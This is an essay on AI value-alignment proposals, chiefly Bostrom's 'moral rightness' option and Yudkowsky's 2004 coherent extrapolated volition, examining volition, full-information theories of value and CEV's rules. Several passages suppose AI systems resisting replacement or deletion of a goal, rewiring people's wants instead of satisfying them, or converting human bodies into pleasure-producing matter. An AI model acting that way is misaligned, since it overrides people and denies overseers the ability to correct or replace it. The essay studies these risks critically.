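If a superintelligence would not automatically do what is right, its builders could try to make that its goal. Bostrom discussed this option in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "moral rightness". The programmers would rely on the AI's greater intelligence to work out what is morally right, rather than listing moral rules themselves. The proposal resembles the middle course he had suggested to Yudkowsky in December 1998. It also avoids the weakest step in Yudkowsky's old plan, because the programmers supply the motive to do right.

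Programmers would not have to be sure that moral realism is true to build an AI that aims at moral rightness. Bostrom suggested that an AI that found no suitable moral truths could instead carry out humanity's extrapolated volition or shut itself down. Collective volition also allows for moral truth, since people who knew more might want the AI to follow it. Bostrom saw an advantage in aiming at rightness directly, because people's extrapolated wishes might turn out to be wicked. He also saw that the programmers would have to get the AI to understand "morally right" as they meant it, though philosophers have never agreed on what it means. A mistake in this, he thought, could be disastrous.

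Even if the programmers succeeded, the result might be terrible for people. If the AI found that maximising pleasure is the right thing to do, it might convert all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure per gram. This is Fabulich's worry about spare parts, except that the AI would be morally right. Bostrom considered a weaker goal, under which the AI would follow humanity's extrapolated volition so long as that is morally permissible. But if maximising pleasure is morally required, then keeping anything back for humans is not permissible.

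Bostrom proposed a compromise in which the AI uses almost all of the accessible universe to produce pleasure and keeps the Milky Way for people to live in. This would achieve more than 99.9% of what morality required. He said he was inclined to prefer this option, and accepted that it meant he did not put acting permissibly above everything else.

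## Volition and how it differs from a decision

In June 2002, twelve years before Bostrom weighed moral rightness against people's extrapolated wishes, Yudkowsky explained to the SL4 mailing list why he wanted Friendliness to start from wishes. He wrote that he had moved away from a morality of life, truth and joy, and now treated freedom as the central good and the other three as things that people are free to value. His test case was someone who says "I want to die". Yudkowsky thought that this person's opinion overrides whatever value he himself sees in life.

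He was already having second thoughts about making freedom the only value. In the same message he leaned slightly towards an AI that would respect people's freedom but also have moral views of its own. He would build one only if he would be comfortable with other people building an AI that respected his freedom but might disagree with his morals.

Even if a person's opinion should win, we still have to decide which of her opinions counts. Suppose she says she wants to die because her doctor told her she has an incurable disease, but the laboratory mixed up her sample with another patient's. Keeping quiet about the mistake would not respect her freedom. Yudkowsky gave part of an answer in 2002, when he wanted a mature AI to use its own best model of the facts in moral judgements that depend on them, rather than predict what a human would believe. In 2004 he gave this idea a definition and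 an example.

### Fred and the two boxes

A person's volition is what they would choose without the relevant mistakes and limits. In Yudkowsky's example, only one of two boxes contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A, while his volition is for box B. The woman with the wrong test result is in the same position, since she asks for something she would not choose if she knew the truth.

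Yudkowsky describes in four ways what would be wrong with handing Fred box A. Fred would be disappointed, and he would have been happier with box B. He would later wish he had chosen differently. He really wanted "the box containing the diamond", and asked for A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B. All four fit this case, but disappointment and regret are only signs that someone did not get what he wanted.

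Suppose that box A contains a piece of cut glass. Fred takes it home, never learns that it is glass, and treasures it until he dies. He is satisfied, but he did not get what he would have chosen had he known. A drug that made him delighted with an empty box would have the same result. So an AI that aimed at later satisfaction could change Fred instead of finding him the diamond, much as the AI in Yudkowsky's 2001 dialogue offered to rewire its programmer.

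Volition also differs from welfare, or how well Fred's life goes for Fred. He may want the diamond to pay his sister's debts, and still want this after learning that it will leave him poor and that she will never thank him. Sobel (2009) notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that philosophers who define welfare by informed wishes have usually excluded some of those wishes, to leave room for informed self-sacrifice like Fred's, but have found it hard to say which. Yudkowsky can include them all in a person's volition because he is not defining welfare.

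Experimental evidence also counts against relying on what people say they prefer. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, describe a study in which men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected, then asked him to explain his choice. Very few men noticed the switch, and the others readily gave reasons for preferring the woman in the photograph they had been handed, such as liking her smile, even when the woman they had actually chosen looked solemn.

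Knowing Fred's volition does not tell a helper how to act on it. Yudkowsky lists options that respect Fred's decision to very different degrees: advising him to ask for the other box, letting him look inside, handing him box B, quietly moving the diamond into box A, destroying box A with a flamethrower, and letting him make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

A helper also has to work out what the volition is, and Yudkowsky remarks that nobody has a display of it on the back of their neck. A later comment, evidently his, on the forum post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes the basic method. The AI builds a model that predicts a person's decisions, separates the person's values from his factual beliefs, replaces those beliefs with its own and runs the model again. If he is about to drink bleach because he thinks it is water, the first run predicts that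 he will drink it and the second predicts that he will ask for water. The comment admits that an accurate model of a human would be very messy. The model also may not divide neatly into values and beliefs, since a thought like "Steve deserves to die" seems to be a bit of both.

Extrapolation, which means predicting what someone would decide with more knowledge, thought and moral growth, can go much further than this. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer and asks what his volition would be regarding the code of a Friendly AI. Fred would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. He might turn out in many different ways, and the different Freds would probably write different AIs. But even Fred as he is now, who has never seen a paperclip, would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

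### Fred and Steve

In Yudkowsky's harder case, Fred has decided to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts other people and that someone has to stop him. Yudkowsky supposes that an AI can look inside Fred's mind. It finds that Fred hates Steve and that his stated reasons are rationalisations. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and that he hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that Fred will learn no such beings exist, but that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger. It then works out what he would want if he hated Steve less, and finds that he would repudiate the murder and be horrified that he had planned it.

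Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. He adds that he would refuse to help with a murder anyway, and that he is asking only whether assisting would count as helping Fred.

The AI has done more than correct a factual mistake, since Fred already knows what murder is and that Steve will die. It has weakened one of his motives and justified this by another, his wish to be a better person. That wish is a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires, such as the wish not to want cake. Yudkowsky thought that if people could routinely modify themselves, regretting a murder after shedding one's hatred would seem no different from regretting the choice of box A after learning where the diamond was.

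But Fred may want Steve dead much more than he wants to stop hating him. According to Sobel, the philosopher Michael Smith has argued that if reasons come only from desires, nothing justifies favouring a second-order desire (a desire about one's own desires) over a stronger ordinary one. Yudkowsky's rule is that a person's volition should take into account only the desires that the person would want it to. This excludes Fred's hatred, but it does so by letting Fred's views about his desires override the desires themselves, and Smith's argument casts doubt on that priority.

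The same procedure could also produce a murder. A different Fred, who grew up in a blood feud, might be ashamed of pitying Steve and wish he were hard enough to do his duty. If the AI extrapolated him with less pity, the extrapolated Fred would kill Steve and be proud of it. Unless more knowledge or thought changed his mind about feuds, the killing would apparently belong to his volition. Yudkowsky distinguished "human", what people are, from "humane", what they wish they were, and hoped the humane would turn out kinder. That may be true of most people, but the definition of volition doesn't guarantee it.

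### Spread, muddle and distance

More can go wrong with a longer extrapolation. Yudkowsky proposed three ways to measure these problems, but he called the measures ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

Spread is how unpredictable the result is. There is no spread if you will certainly want a banana tomorrow, or certainly not want one. There is some if you have a 30% chance of wanting one, depending on something random, unknown or too hard to compute. Accounting for a person's wish to be better can reduce spread, as when someone is torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. It can also increase spread, because someone who has not decided what kind of person to be has left hundreds of other choices open.

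Muddle is self-contradiction in a person's volition. For example, a person might not want a banana if they got one, but complain indignantly that they wanted it if they didn't. Fred is muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would still be indignant to find box A empty. An AI might predict all of this with complete confidence, so a volition can be muddled without having any spread.

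Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now, and how firm the steps of the extrapolation are. It is zero at his actual decision. At a short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation, as Fred would about box B. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious, and Yudkowsky puts the sparing of Steve here. At a long distance, he would not understand the volition well enough even to find it outrageous.

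Yudkowsky warned people not to use the concept of volition to justify managing one another. In everyday life, he wrote, nobody should extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky argued that people extrapolate unreliably and have an evolved tendency to interfere in others' lives "for their own good". He allowed exceptions, such as between parents and children, but called these exceptions dangerous.

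Yudkowsky did not hold an AI to the same rule, writing that "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies". He saw little moral difference between a genie shooting Fred and a genie explaining to Fred why his wish was dangerous, then granting it because Fred indignantly told it to stop arguing.

Both of his reasons concern human failings, so they would not apply to a machine that predicted people accurately and had no urge to dominate them. But humans with those same failings would have to judge whether they had built such a machine. His reasons also leave out the possibility that Fred has a right to make his own decision even when someone else can see that he will regret it. That right had been close to Yudkowsky's central value in 2002. By 2004 freedom was one of the things that people's volitions might favour. A person's decision still counted for something, but the horror that their future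 self would predictably feel could outweigh it.

### Full-information theories of value

Philosophers had developed a similar idea for a different purpose, to say what is good for a person. On full-information theories, a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew everything relevant. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) shows the appeal of this idea with examples. Loeb is thirsty, but would not want to drink from a glass if he learned that it held poison. He wants to see a man hanged, but would stop wanting this if he learned that the man was the defence attorney and not the accused.

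In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive after the person repeatedly and vividly called the relevant facts to mind. Peter Railton (1986) treated the informed self as an adviser, asking what it would want the actual self to want in the actual self's situation, rather than what it would want for itself. For example, someone who wants to see a film has a reason to look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and has no wish to look it up. Rosati (1995) called such views "Ideal Advisor" theories.

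Neither test would necessarily rule out killing Steve. If Fred still hated Steve when vividly aware of all the facts, his desire to kill Steve would be rational by Brandt's standard, and a fully informed Fred might advise the actual Fred to go ahead. Yudkowsky's "more the people we wished we were" requires a change of character as well as more information.

This addition needs its own justification. Sobel reports that David Enoch asked why anyone should idealise desires if desires are what make things good. People change the battery in a watch because the watch is supposed to track the time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would not matter. Sobel replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what their options would be like, just as ice-cream tasters cleanse their palates between flavours. This explains why Fred's volition is for box B, but not why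 the AI should reduce his hatred, since hating Steve need not give Fred a false idea of what killing him would be like. The justification for reducing it has to be that Fred himself wants to hate less.

Muehlhauser and a co-author who posts as crazy88 argue that the two projects also have different standards of success. A philosopher who defines a person's good needs a definition that gives a plausible and unambiguous answer in every case. An AI that extrapolates someone's volition is trying to find out what she values, and it can be useful without being perfect. This is a sensible use of the idea, but Yudkowsky did not always keep to it. In 2004 he wrote that all he could do was take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, "and call it the right answer".

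### Whether there is one informed self

David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that full-information theories are unworkable. One difficulty is that a person's outlook changes over time, and so would that of her informed self. She would have a series of informed selves advising her, and they might disagree.

Another difficulty is how an adviser could become fully informed. Sobel held that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make her unable to experience another without bias. Yudkowsky's Fred, for example, would have to experience both his present life and that of an AI programmer to compare them. But once he has been a programmer, he cannot live as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers. He could forget each life before starting the next and recover all his memories at the end, but he would then judge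 the hunter-gatherer's life from an outlook quite unlike the hunter-gatherer's own. Sobel also thought that this process might drive a person insane.

Rosati reached a similar conclusion by comparing a life of sympathetic attention to others with one of resolute obtuseness. She argued that each life can be fully appreciated only by a certain sort of person, and that an adviser who could appreciate both would be too changeable to have a personality of her own from which to prefer either. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, thought she had shown that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He also suggested that Rosati might accept a theory that required only as much information as a person is capable of having.

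Yudkowsky's account deals with part of this objection. He did not assume that Fred would grow up in only one way, and where the possible Freds differ unpredictably, the AI should take the spread into account and leave options open. A philosopher defining Fred's good cannot so easily leave the disagreement unresolved, although one reader of *Against utilitarianism*, a forum summary of Sobel's argument, thought that two lives may be incomparable when informed selves disagree about which to recommend. gwern, who wrote the summary, argued that Sobel's case fails if the adviser can make mistakes.

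Spread measures unpredictability, so it does not capture predictable disagreement between more informed versions of Fred. For example, the AI might be certain that he would prefer the forest after ten years of learning and the city after fifty. Yudkowsky described the ideal as giving someone new knowledge, having him think for a year, and seeing his opinion after he had grown up for fifty years, but he gave no reason for stopping at fifty. The preference for the forest has less distance if it would be easier to explain to Fred now, but that does not make it wiser.

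In his later comment, Yudkowsky said that the problem of many voices had been on his list since the beginning, and that the best model so far was Bostrom's parliament, in which versions of Fred from various starting times and lines of development would vote and trade with one another. Muehlhauser and crazy88 thought this answered the objection, but saw that someone would still have to choose the members. If most of the lives Fred could lead would drive him mad, a randomly selected parliament would consist mostly of mad versions of him.

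Yudkowsky also doubted that the best judge of a life is always someone who has lived it. If he became a heroin addict, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he did not want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. He wanted the AI to judge such experiences by his present values. This works for heroin, but Fred's present values might also lead him to dismiss what he would come to love about mathematics, so the AI would need some way to distinguish learning to love something from becoming addicted to it.

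### Whether the informed self has authority

Even if Fred had a single informed self, he might not care what it wanted. Rosati argued that what is good for someone must connect with what she cares about. Norlin illustrates this with a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self needs empathy to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, but the person herself may lack it. Her informed self's wishes may then give her no more reason to change than the wishes of an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self would give a chocolate-hater to order chocolate pie. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related point that the limits a full-information theory removes play "a fundamental role" in shaping how people value things.

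Sobel thought that the informed self might even consider the actual person better off dead. Someone who had known far richer lives might see an ordinary life the way people might see their own after severe brain damage. Yudkowsky replied that people feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains, and that an AI would have to remove this bias anyway to get consistent preferences. The informed self would then judge the actual person's life by how good it is for that person, and would not see it as a terrible loss compared with its own.

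Yudkowsky's account answers the objection about authority best at short distances, as when Fred would readily agree that he wants box B. At a medium distance, he would agree after long education, but the education may itself change him. If the tactless woman acquired empathy, it would seem obvious to her afterwards that she ought to be gentler, but Rosati asks why that should matter to her now.

The woman may have a reason if she already wishes she were kinder. Rosati had objected that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies in a similar way, by treating a person's ideals as part of those motives. Yudkowsky does much the same when he extrapolates people's wishes to be better. If the woman has no such wish, this reply does not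 show that she has a reason.

In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that a person needs a rational way to acquire a desire, so his informed self can reasonably want him to have only those desires it could convey to him. Yudkowsky's concept of distance measures something similar, but his AI could act on a volition that Fred never came to understand.

Yudkowsky did propose to limit this. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason anyone today can understand. He thought this might not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably was a good reason to stop them destroying it. Distance would weaken instructions to act much faster than it weakened prohibitions. Two days later he no longer thought that this rule necessarily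 belonged in the process the programmers would start. Even with the rule, Fred could face a prohibition that nobody could explain to him.

The AI also needs a standard for which changes are improvements. Samantha Atkins asked about the volition people would have once they were wise enough, and Yudkowsky answered that the AI can learn what "wiser" means only from people's own judgement of wisdom. The AI could work out what definition of wisdom people would choose if they knew more and thought faster, and then use that definition for the next step. Starting with the definition they would choose if they were wiser would be circular. Few people would object to knowing more, so the first step has some authority, but it is less clear that they would still recognise themselves after ten steps.

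Yudkowsky denied that humanity's extrapolated volition would have any moral authority. He wrote that if an AI acted on it and he disagreed, he would not be under the slightest obligation to change his mind. This partly avoids Rosati's objection, because nobody is telling Fred what he ought to value. But the AI would still change Fred's life over his protests, based on what a hypothetical Fred would want. Yudkowsky's justification is that Fred would otherwise regret the outcome. This is convincing when Fred is about to open an empty box, but much less so when he would have to become a very different person before he felt any regret.

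## How the 2004 proposal was meant to work

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should extrapolate the volitions of all humankind, find where they agreed, and act on that agreement. He first called this collective volition, and a notice on the Foresight Institute's site directed readers to an essay of that name on the SL4 Wiki.

The surviving PDF is a revised text under the later name, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). It keeps some of the old wording, such as a question about why anyone would "extrapolate a collective volition". Hibbard's critique of December 2005 allows a partial check, because it refers to seven passages of the earlier version by their headings or opening words. All seven are in the PDF, with tiny differences. In one heading Hibbard has "human nature" where the PDF has "humane nature", but he may have miscopied it, since Yudkowsky deliberately distinguishes the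 two words. So the essay probably kept its structure, though individual sentences may have changed.

### Why Yudkowsky refused to write a list

The obvious way to give an AI good values is to write down a few moral principles and have it follow them. Yudkowsky thought this would go badly even if the AI followed them perfectly. He asked readers to imagine a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, as a sum of parts U1 + U2 + U3 and so on, with one part for each human drive. People have hundreds of drives. Programmers who try to copy ten of them will get rough versions, so that their V1 does not quite match U1, but that is the smaller problem. The AI will give no weight at all to anything from U11 to U245. (He used 245 to stand for "hundreds" and had not counted.)

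An example with three drives and invented scores shows how leaving one out changes an AI's choice. Suppose an ordinary life scores 5 for safety, 4 for comfort and 6 for liberty, a total of 15. A life in which robots prevent every accident and every upset scores 10, 9 and −30, a total of −11. An AI with only safety and comfort on its list scores these lives 9 and 19, so it brings in the robots. It will give up any amount of liberty for a little more safety. Yudkowsky's own example was the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from harm and distress without regard for their liberty.

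Yudkowsky also thought that people who write such lists forget that their usual listeners are human, a mistake he called anthropomorphism. When a teacher tells her students to do no harm, they understand roughly what she means because their emotions are much like hers. An AI built from scratch has no such background, so the same words could affect it completely differently.

A fixed list also leaves no room for moral growth. Slavery once seemed normal and harmless to many people, and Yudkowsky wondered which modern practices would horrify later generations. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. He complained that he had seen no other proposal that allowed for the possibility that the programmers had chosen the wrong principles. This was unfair to Bostrom, whose 1999 human-rights proposal had done so.

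Yudkowsky admitted that human psychology is not based on utility functions. This does not undermine his argument, which depends only on the premises that people care about a great many things and that a powerful AI will sacrifice whatever its makers left out. The argument is weaker against a list of values that includes freedom of choice. Goertzel's list contains only joy, growth and choice, but if choice has enough weight, people can look after many of their other values without the AI's help.

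Programmers might also use a few principles as limits on an AI that gets the rest of its values another way. Yudkowsky opposed this because he did not trust himself, or any other programmer, to pick the right limits. The sum of drives is not an argument against using such limits.

### The definition, clause by clause

Yudkowsky defined coherent extrapolated volition, in what he called poetic terms, as what people would wish under a series of conditions, and then explained each condition. The AI would model people's minds, change the models to meet those conditions, and predict what the changed people would decide. He wanted the programmers to frame the question so that the answer was a matter of simple fact, which any system good at weighing evidence could try to approximate.

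The first condition is that people "knew more". The AI corrects a person's false beliefs in its model of that person, so the modelled Fred asks for the box with the diamond in it.

The next condition is that people "thought faster". In Yudkowsky's example, you plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought you would see and prefer a more elegant way that takes only three ropes and a teddy bear. He extended this condition to thinking smarter, for instance with more neurons. These changes are rather different, because anybody can spend another week on a problem, whereas someone with twice as many neurons might no longer want the banana. Yudkowsky relied on his measure of distance to account for the difference.

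People would also be "more the people we wished we were". Under this condition the AI reduces Fred's hatred of Steve, because Fred hopes to stop hating. The AI takes account of everyone's ideals for themselves as well as their existing characters.

Finally, the AI was to predict what people would want if they had "grown up farther together". People change one another's minds, so Yudkowsky wanted the AI to predict their conversations and friendships too, rather than what each person would become if she made all her decisions alone. He hoped this would include the social forces that make people nicer. It would also include the forces that make them worse, such as those that lead a village to burn a witch. He answered that people might judge some influences not worth extrapolating, such as trash-talk television. The influences behind the witch-burning would then be left out if the villagers,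 on reflection, would want that.

He didn't specify an order for these four changes, although the order could affect the result. For example, a nun might wish her faith were stronger. If the AI first strengthens her faith and then tells her everything historians know about scripture, she may find a way to reconcile the history with her faith. If she learns the history first, she may no longer want stronger faith.

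Under the definition, the AI should act "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", meaning where the possible futures it predicts have the same outcome. If humankind abandons private property in half of those futures and keeps it in the other half, the AI should leave people to settle the matter. Yudkowsky later explained that "coherent" was an instruction to act only on the parts of people's extrapolated volitions that agree, not a claim that the volitions would agree.

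The AI should also act where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Coherence means agreement between people, whereas convergence means agreement between the possible futures the AI considers. Suppose the AI predicted with near certainty that half of humankind would always want private property and the other half would always want it gone. The prediction would be convergent, but the AI would have no mandate because people would permanently disagree.

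Two further clauses apply the definition to itself. People's volitions should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so the AI first determines which of Fred's desires he would want it to count, and then what sort of AI he would want. They should also be "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", which Yudkowsky said he was arbitrarily declaring to mean that the process can rewrite itself or replace itself entirely. Much of the proposal depends on this last clause, though its explanation is the shortest of any.

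### How much agreement the AI would need

Yudkowsky used "coherence" to mean strong, clear agreement among many extrapolated volitions, not countered by strong disagreement. It rises as more people agree, and further if they feel strongly or have a settled philosophy behind their view. It falls as more people disagree, but opponents count for less if their opposition is muddled. He wanted coherence to be easier to counter than to create.

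This is different from a majority vote. Yudkowsky gave the case of a minor, muddled preference that 60% of humanity holds, and said that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% might counter it. He gave no formula, so any calculation has to invent one. Suppose that a group's weight is its share of the population, times the strength of its preference, times the clarity of that preference, with strength and clarity on a scale from 0 to 1:

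- The 60%, with a strength of 0.2 and a clarity of 0.5, have a weight of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06.
- The 10%, with a strength of 0.9 and a clarity of 0.9, have a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081.

The minority prevails, but if the formula ignores clarity, the weights are 0.12 and 0.09 and the majority prevails. Someone would have to choose one of these formulas, or one of many others, before the AI could act, and the choice could decide real disputes.

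Yudkowsky thought the AI might predict a whole population more reliably than any individual, so it would not need to know what each person would decide. For example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition, without being sure about any one person. If its predictions became too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, instead of guessing.

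The AI's influence is what it does on the basis of coherence. It needs a great deal of agreement to steer humankind into a narrow range of futures, and much less to keep humankind out of one. If the AI mistakenly rules out one of 1,000 possible futures, people still have 999 to choose from, but if it mistakenly brings one about, they lose all the others. Yudkowsky was as cautious about muddle and spread as he was about distance in the cheesecake example.

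A veto can exclude a wide range of futures, though. "Let nobody die of old age" is phrased as a prohibition, but it excludes nearly every future that would come about without the AI, because people die of old age in them. Under Yudkowsky's rule it should need wide agreement, because the rule depends on how much a demand excludes, not on how it is phrased. That seems right, but the AI would need a way to measure ranges of futures. If it measures them by how likely they were to happen anyway, the rule will favour the status quo. Yudkowsky himself gave ageing and death as an example of the status quo, which he called the diametric opposite of what he would prefer.

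Hibbard thought this part of the proposal matched his own advice that an AI should give human unhappiness more weight than happiness. The two rules can give different results, because under Yudkowsky's rule a feeling matters only through what people would decide about it. Grief, for example, makes people very unhappy, so it would count heavily in Hibbard's sum, but few people would want an AI to abolish it.

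### A starting point for something else

Yudkowsky used the term "initial dynamic" for the process that the programmers would start. He presented it as a way of finding out what humankind wants, and he expected the answer to be something other than the initial dynamic itself. The AI could work out which method of extrapolation people would want, or more generally what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. In its most general form, the task was to write code that humanity wants to run. That code could turn out to be a better extrapolator, a legislature, a constitution or a god. If people would not want anyone to act on their extrapolated volitions, the AI should make way for whatever they wanted instead or shut itself down.

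This meant that the programmers did not have to get everything right the first time, but the initial dynamic had to work well enough to answer extremely complex questions, including questions about its own faults. Some faults would be easier to repair than others. Suppose the initial dynamic gives too little weight to what people learn from one another. If it still predicts that people would object to this, it can correct itself. If the fault makes it misjudge the people who would object, it will not predict their objection, just as the traffic AI could not learn from accident reports that its own code discarded. Yudkowsky granted that different starting points might lead to different stable results, but he did not much mind so long as each was a nice place to live.

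Yudkowsky used the name "Nice Place to Live" for the separate question of what life under a collective volition might be like if people chose to stay with it. He suggested that the AI set a small number of background rules and leave the details of people's lives alone. The rules would resemble laws of nature more than legislation, and people should be able to learn all of them in a reasonable time. He kept these suggestions out of the initial dynamic because they were guesses, and because a rule that programmers build in is harder to remove later than to add.

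Yudkowsky mixed up these two purposes when he first wrote the essay, but he noticed within two days and revised his view of the rules on coherence and influence. Suppose the initial dynamic allows a change only when nearly everyone's volition supports it, and 80% of people would prefer a system in which change is easier. The initial dynamic would block them, and the programmers' guess about how much agreement to require would stay in force. As Yudkowsky put it, compromise is very hard to get rid of if you have to compromise on how to get rid of it. He therefore decided that a strong enough win might have to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely. He moved the rules on influence to the Nice Place to Live, and would include them in the initial dynamic only if they did not slow down such rewriting. He left the old passage in the essay to show that he was still working on the problem,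 and said he might, for all he knew, scrap the whole idea in 2005.

The revision makes the proposal much less cautious where caution would be most useful. Rewriting the dynamic is the most consequential thing the AI could do, since the new version might drop any protection in the old one. Under the original rules, a clear-headed 10% had some chance of stopping a mistake. After the revision they might not, and Yudkowsky did not say how strong a win would have to be. He accepted this risk because the alternative was to let a handful of programmers bind everyone who came after them. Mistaken programmers are a serious danger too, but that does not remove the danger of a mistaken majority.

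Yudkowsky did not expect the arrangement to be permanent. When Samantha Atkins asked him why humanity should not improve itself instead of accepting a solution from outside, he replied that the best thing he could think of was to live under the collective volition for a while, to give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". He guessed that people would want emergency first aid for their civilisation and would want to do the rest themselves. As they learned more, their decisions would move closer to what the AI predicted they would decide if they knew more. Eventually the two would be the same, and people's actual votes would settle matters without anyone having to add a rule that handed power over.

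Hibbard thought the AI would compute a "final" collective volition in advance and then use it as the values of a superintelligence, whereas he wanted a continuing exchange between the machine and humanity. "Final" is misleading, because much of the proposal concerns replacing the first set of rules. Hibbard was more accurate about who would take part, since people would influence the AI mostly through its predictions of them until direct voting began.

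In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* (2005), Goertzel suggested a way to involve people more. The human race would build one extrapolator and study its results together. A second extrapolator would then predict the volition of the people who had studied those results, and so on. Once successive extrapolators had roughly agreed for a few rounds, people could put some trust in the answer. If the first extrapolator were perfectly accurate, the others would only repeat its results, but Goertzel expected it to rely on many approximations. He offered the idea mainly for amusement, since he thought an accurate extrapolator would be far harder to build than a superhuman AI.

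Yudkowsky had already opposed letting people see an extrapolator's reasoning. He guessed that this would hurt them, because they needed to invent their own philosophies, and he wanted a CEV that would "shut up and help". His worry raises a problem for Goertzel's test. People who read an official prediction of what they would think if they were wiser may well decide to think it. The next extrapolator's output would then match the last one's, and nobody could tell whether the first prediction had been accurate or people had merely deferred to it. Yudkowsky's silent version, however, would leave people unable to find out why the rules they lived under had changed.

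### Deciding and wanting

In June 2004 Michael Roy Ames told the list that he found it confusing to talk about a collective volition *doing* something. He took it to be data that the AI would use to help work out what humans want to do, before finding a way to get there from the present situation.

Yudkowsky replied on 12 June that his wording had been confusing, but that what he was describing was confusing too. The AI was to be an approximation to the collective volition rather than use it as data. It would treat its own decisions as estimates of what extrapolated humankind would decide.

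He insisted on this for a practical reason. An AI built to satisfy human wants could alter the wants, as in his later example of the iron atoms. List members called this kind of shortcut wireheading, after experiments in which wires stimulate the brain's pleasure centres. An AI that approximates humankind's decisions has to treat the alteration itself as one of those decisions. It has to work out whether extrapolated people would choose to have their wants simplified, and presumably they would not. Their satisfaction afterwards would count only if they would decide that it should.

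His second reason was that a list of wants leaves some questions open. A couple who know exactly what they want in a house still have to decide whether to take the first one that is good enough or keep looking for the best. Yudkowsky mentioned this choice, between satisficing and maximising, as hard to describe in terms of expected utility. He also mentioned the choice of whether to allow infinite utilities. If an AI considers only what people want, its programmers have to answer such questions, but an AI that considers what people would *decide* can take the answers from them as well.

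Yudkowsky found some support in the original theorem about expected utility, which starts with a set of decisions and shows that, if they meet certain consistency conditions, they can be summarised as the pursuit of a utility function. In that sense, we deduce what people want from what they decide. Human decisions do not meet the conditions, so he thought that an AI should model the process that produces them and treat utility as one possible summary of that process.

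Yudkowsky also rejected giving the AI the constant goal "do what extrapolated humankind would decide", but did not spell out what was wrong with it. The likely problem is that such an AI could resist being replaced. Suppose that extrapolated humankind would decide to hand everything over to an elected parliament. An AI with the constant goal may predict that the parliament will sometimes depart from what extrapolated humankind would have decided. It then has a reason to refuse, much like the AI of 2001 that would not let its programmer delete a supergoal. An AI that regards its decisions as humankind's own has no separate goal to protect, so it sets up the parliament.

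This account assumes that the AI works correctly. Yudkowsky wrote that he was not sure how to formally define the central step, getting from a messy human decision process to a summary that a machine could use. He said that the AI would be transparent, meaning that switching it on would amount to humankind acting, "*If the FAI works correctly*" (his emphasis). An AI with a distorted picture of humankind's decisions would also treat its own decisions as humankind's, and would act on them just as readily.

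### Room for moral truth

The AI in this proposal extrapolates human volitions and does not look for objective morality. Some readers asked why anyone should care about extrapolated volitions. Yudkowsky answered that a human brain had produced any thought they had about what people should care about instead. The extrapolation covers the whole psychology of human decisions, including moral argument, so it would take that thought into account. He did not mean this to debunk morality, since he held that moral statements lose no force by having physical causes, as everything does.

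He used this to deal with moral realism. If there is a chain of moral reasoning that any human who hears it with an open mind must accept, then people who knew more and had thought longer would accept it, and the initial dynamic would produce it on the next round. The programmers would not have to know what it was or believe that it existed. He told readers that the proposal would work even if the source of all goodness were the Pnakotic Manuscripts, a set of ancient texts in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Stranger possibilities needed no special code either. If human judgement relied on some power of carbon atoms that silicon lacked, the AI would find that it could not predict people's moral judgements, and the attempt would fail early and harmlessly.

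Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a single moral theory to be found that would persuade everyone. He expected that people would have to answer moral questions the hard way, by making decisions.

A moral realist should find the proposal better than nothing, and better than a fixed list of principles. Programmers in 1800 who wrote their principles into a machine could have made slavery permanent, whereas extrapolating from the people of 1800 might have led to the discovery that slavery was wrong. As Bostrom later pointed out, the AI could also investigate moral truth directly if people would want it to.

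But the AI detects only what would persuade people, and a moral realist does not think that persuading people makes something true. Suppose it is a moral truth that a stranger's child matters as much as one's own. Parents may have evolved so that no amount of knowledge, thought or self-improvement would bring them to accept it. The extrapolation would then leave this truth out, and nothing in the process would reveal the omission. The extrapolation could also include a falsehood if an argument for it appealed to a weakness that all humans share and none would disown. In 2001 Yudkowsky had wanted his AI to look for an objective morality and, if it found one, to correct its goals accordingly. The AI in the 2004 proposal would do this only if the extrapolated people wanted it to.

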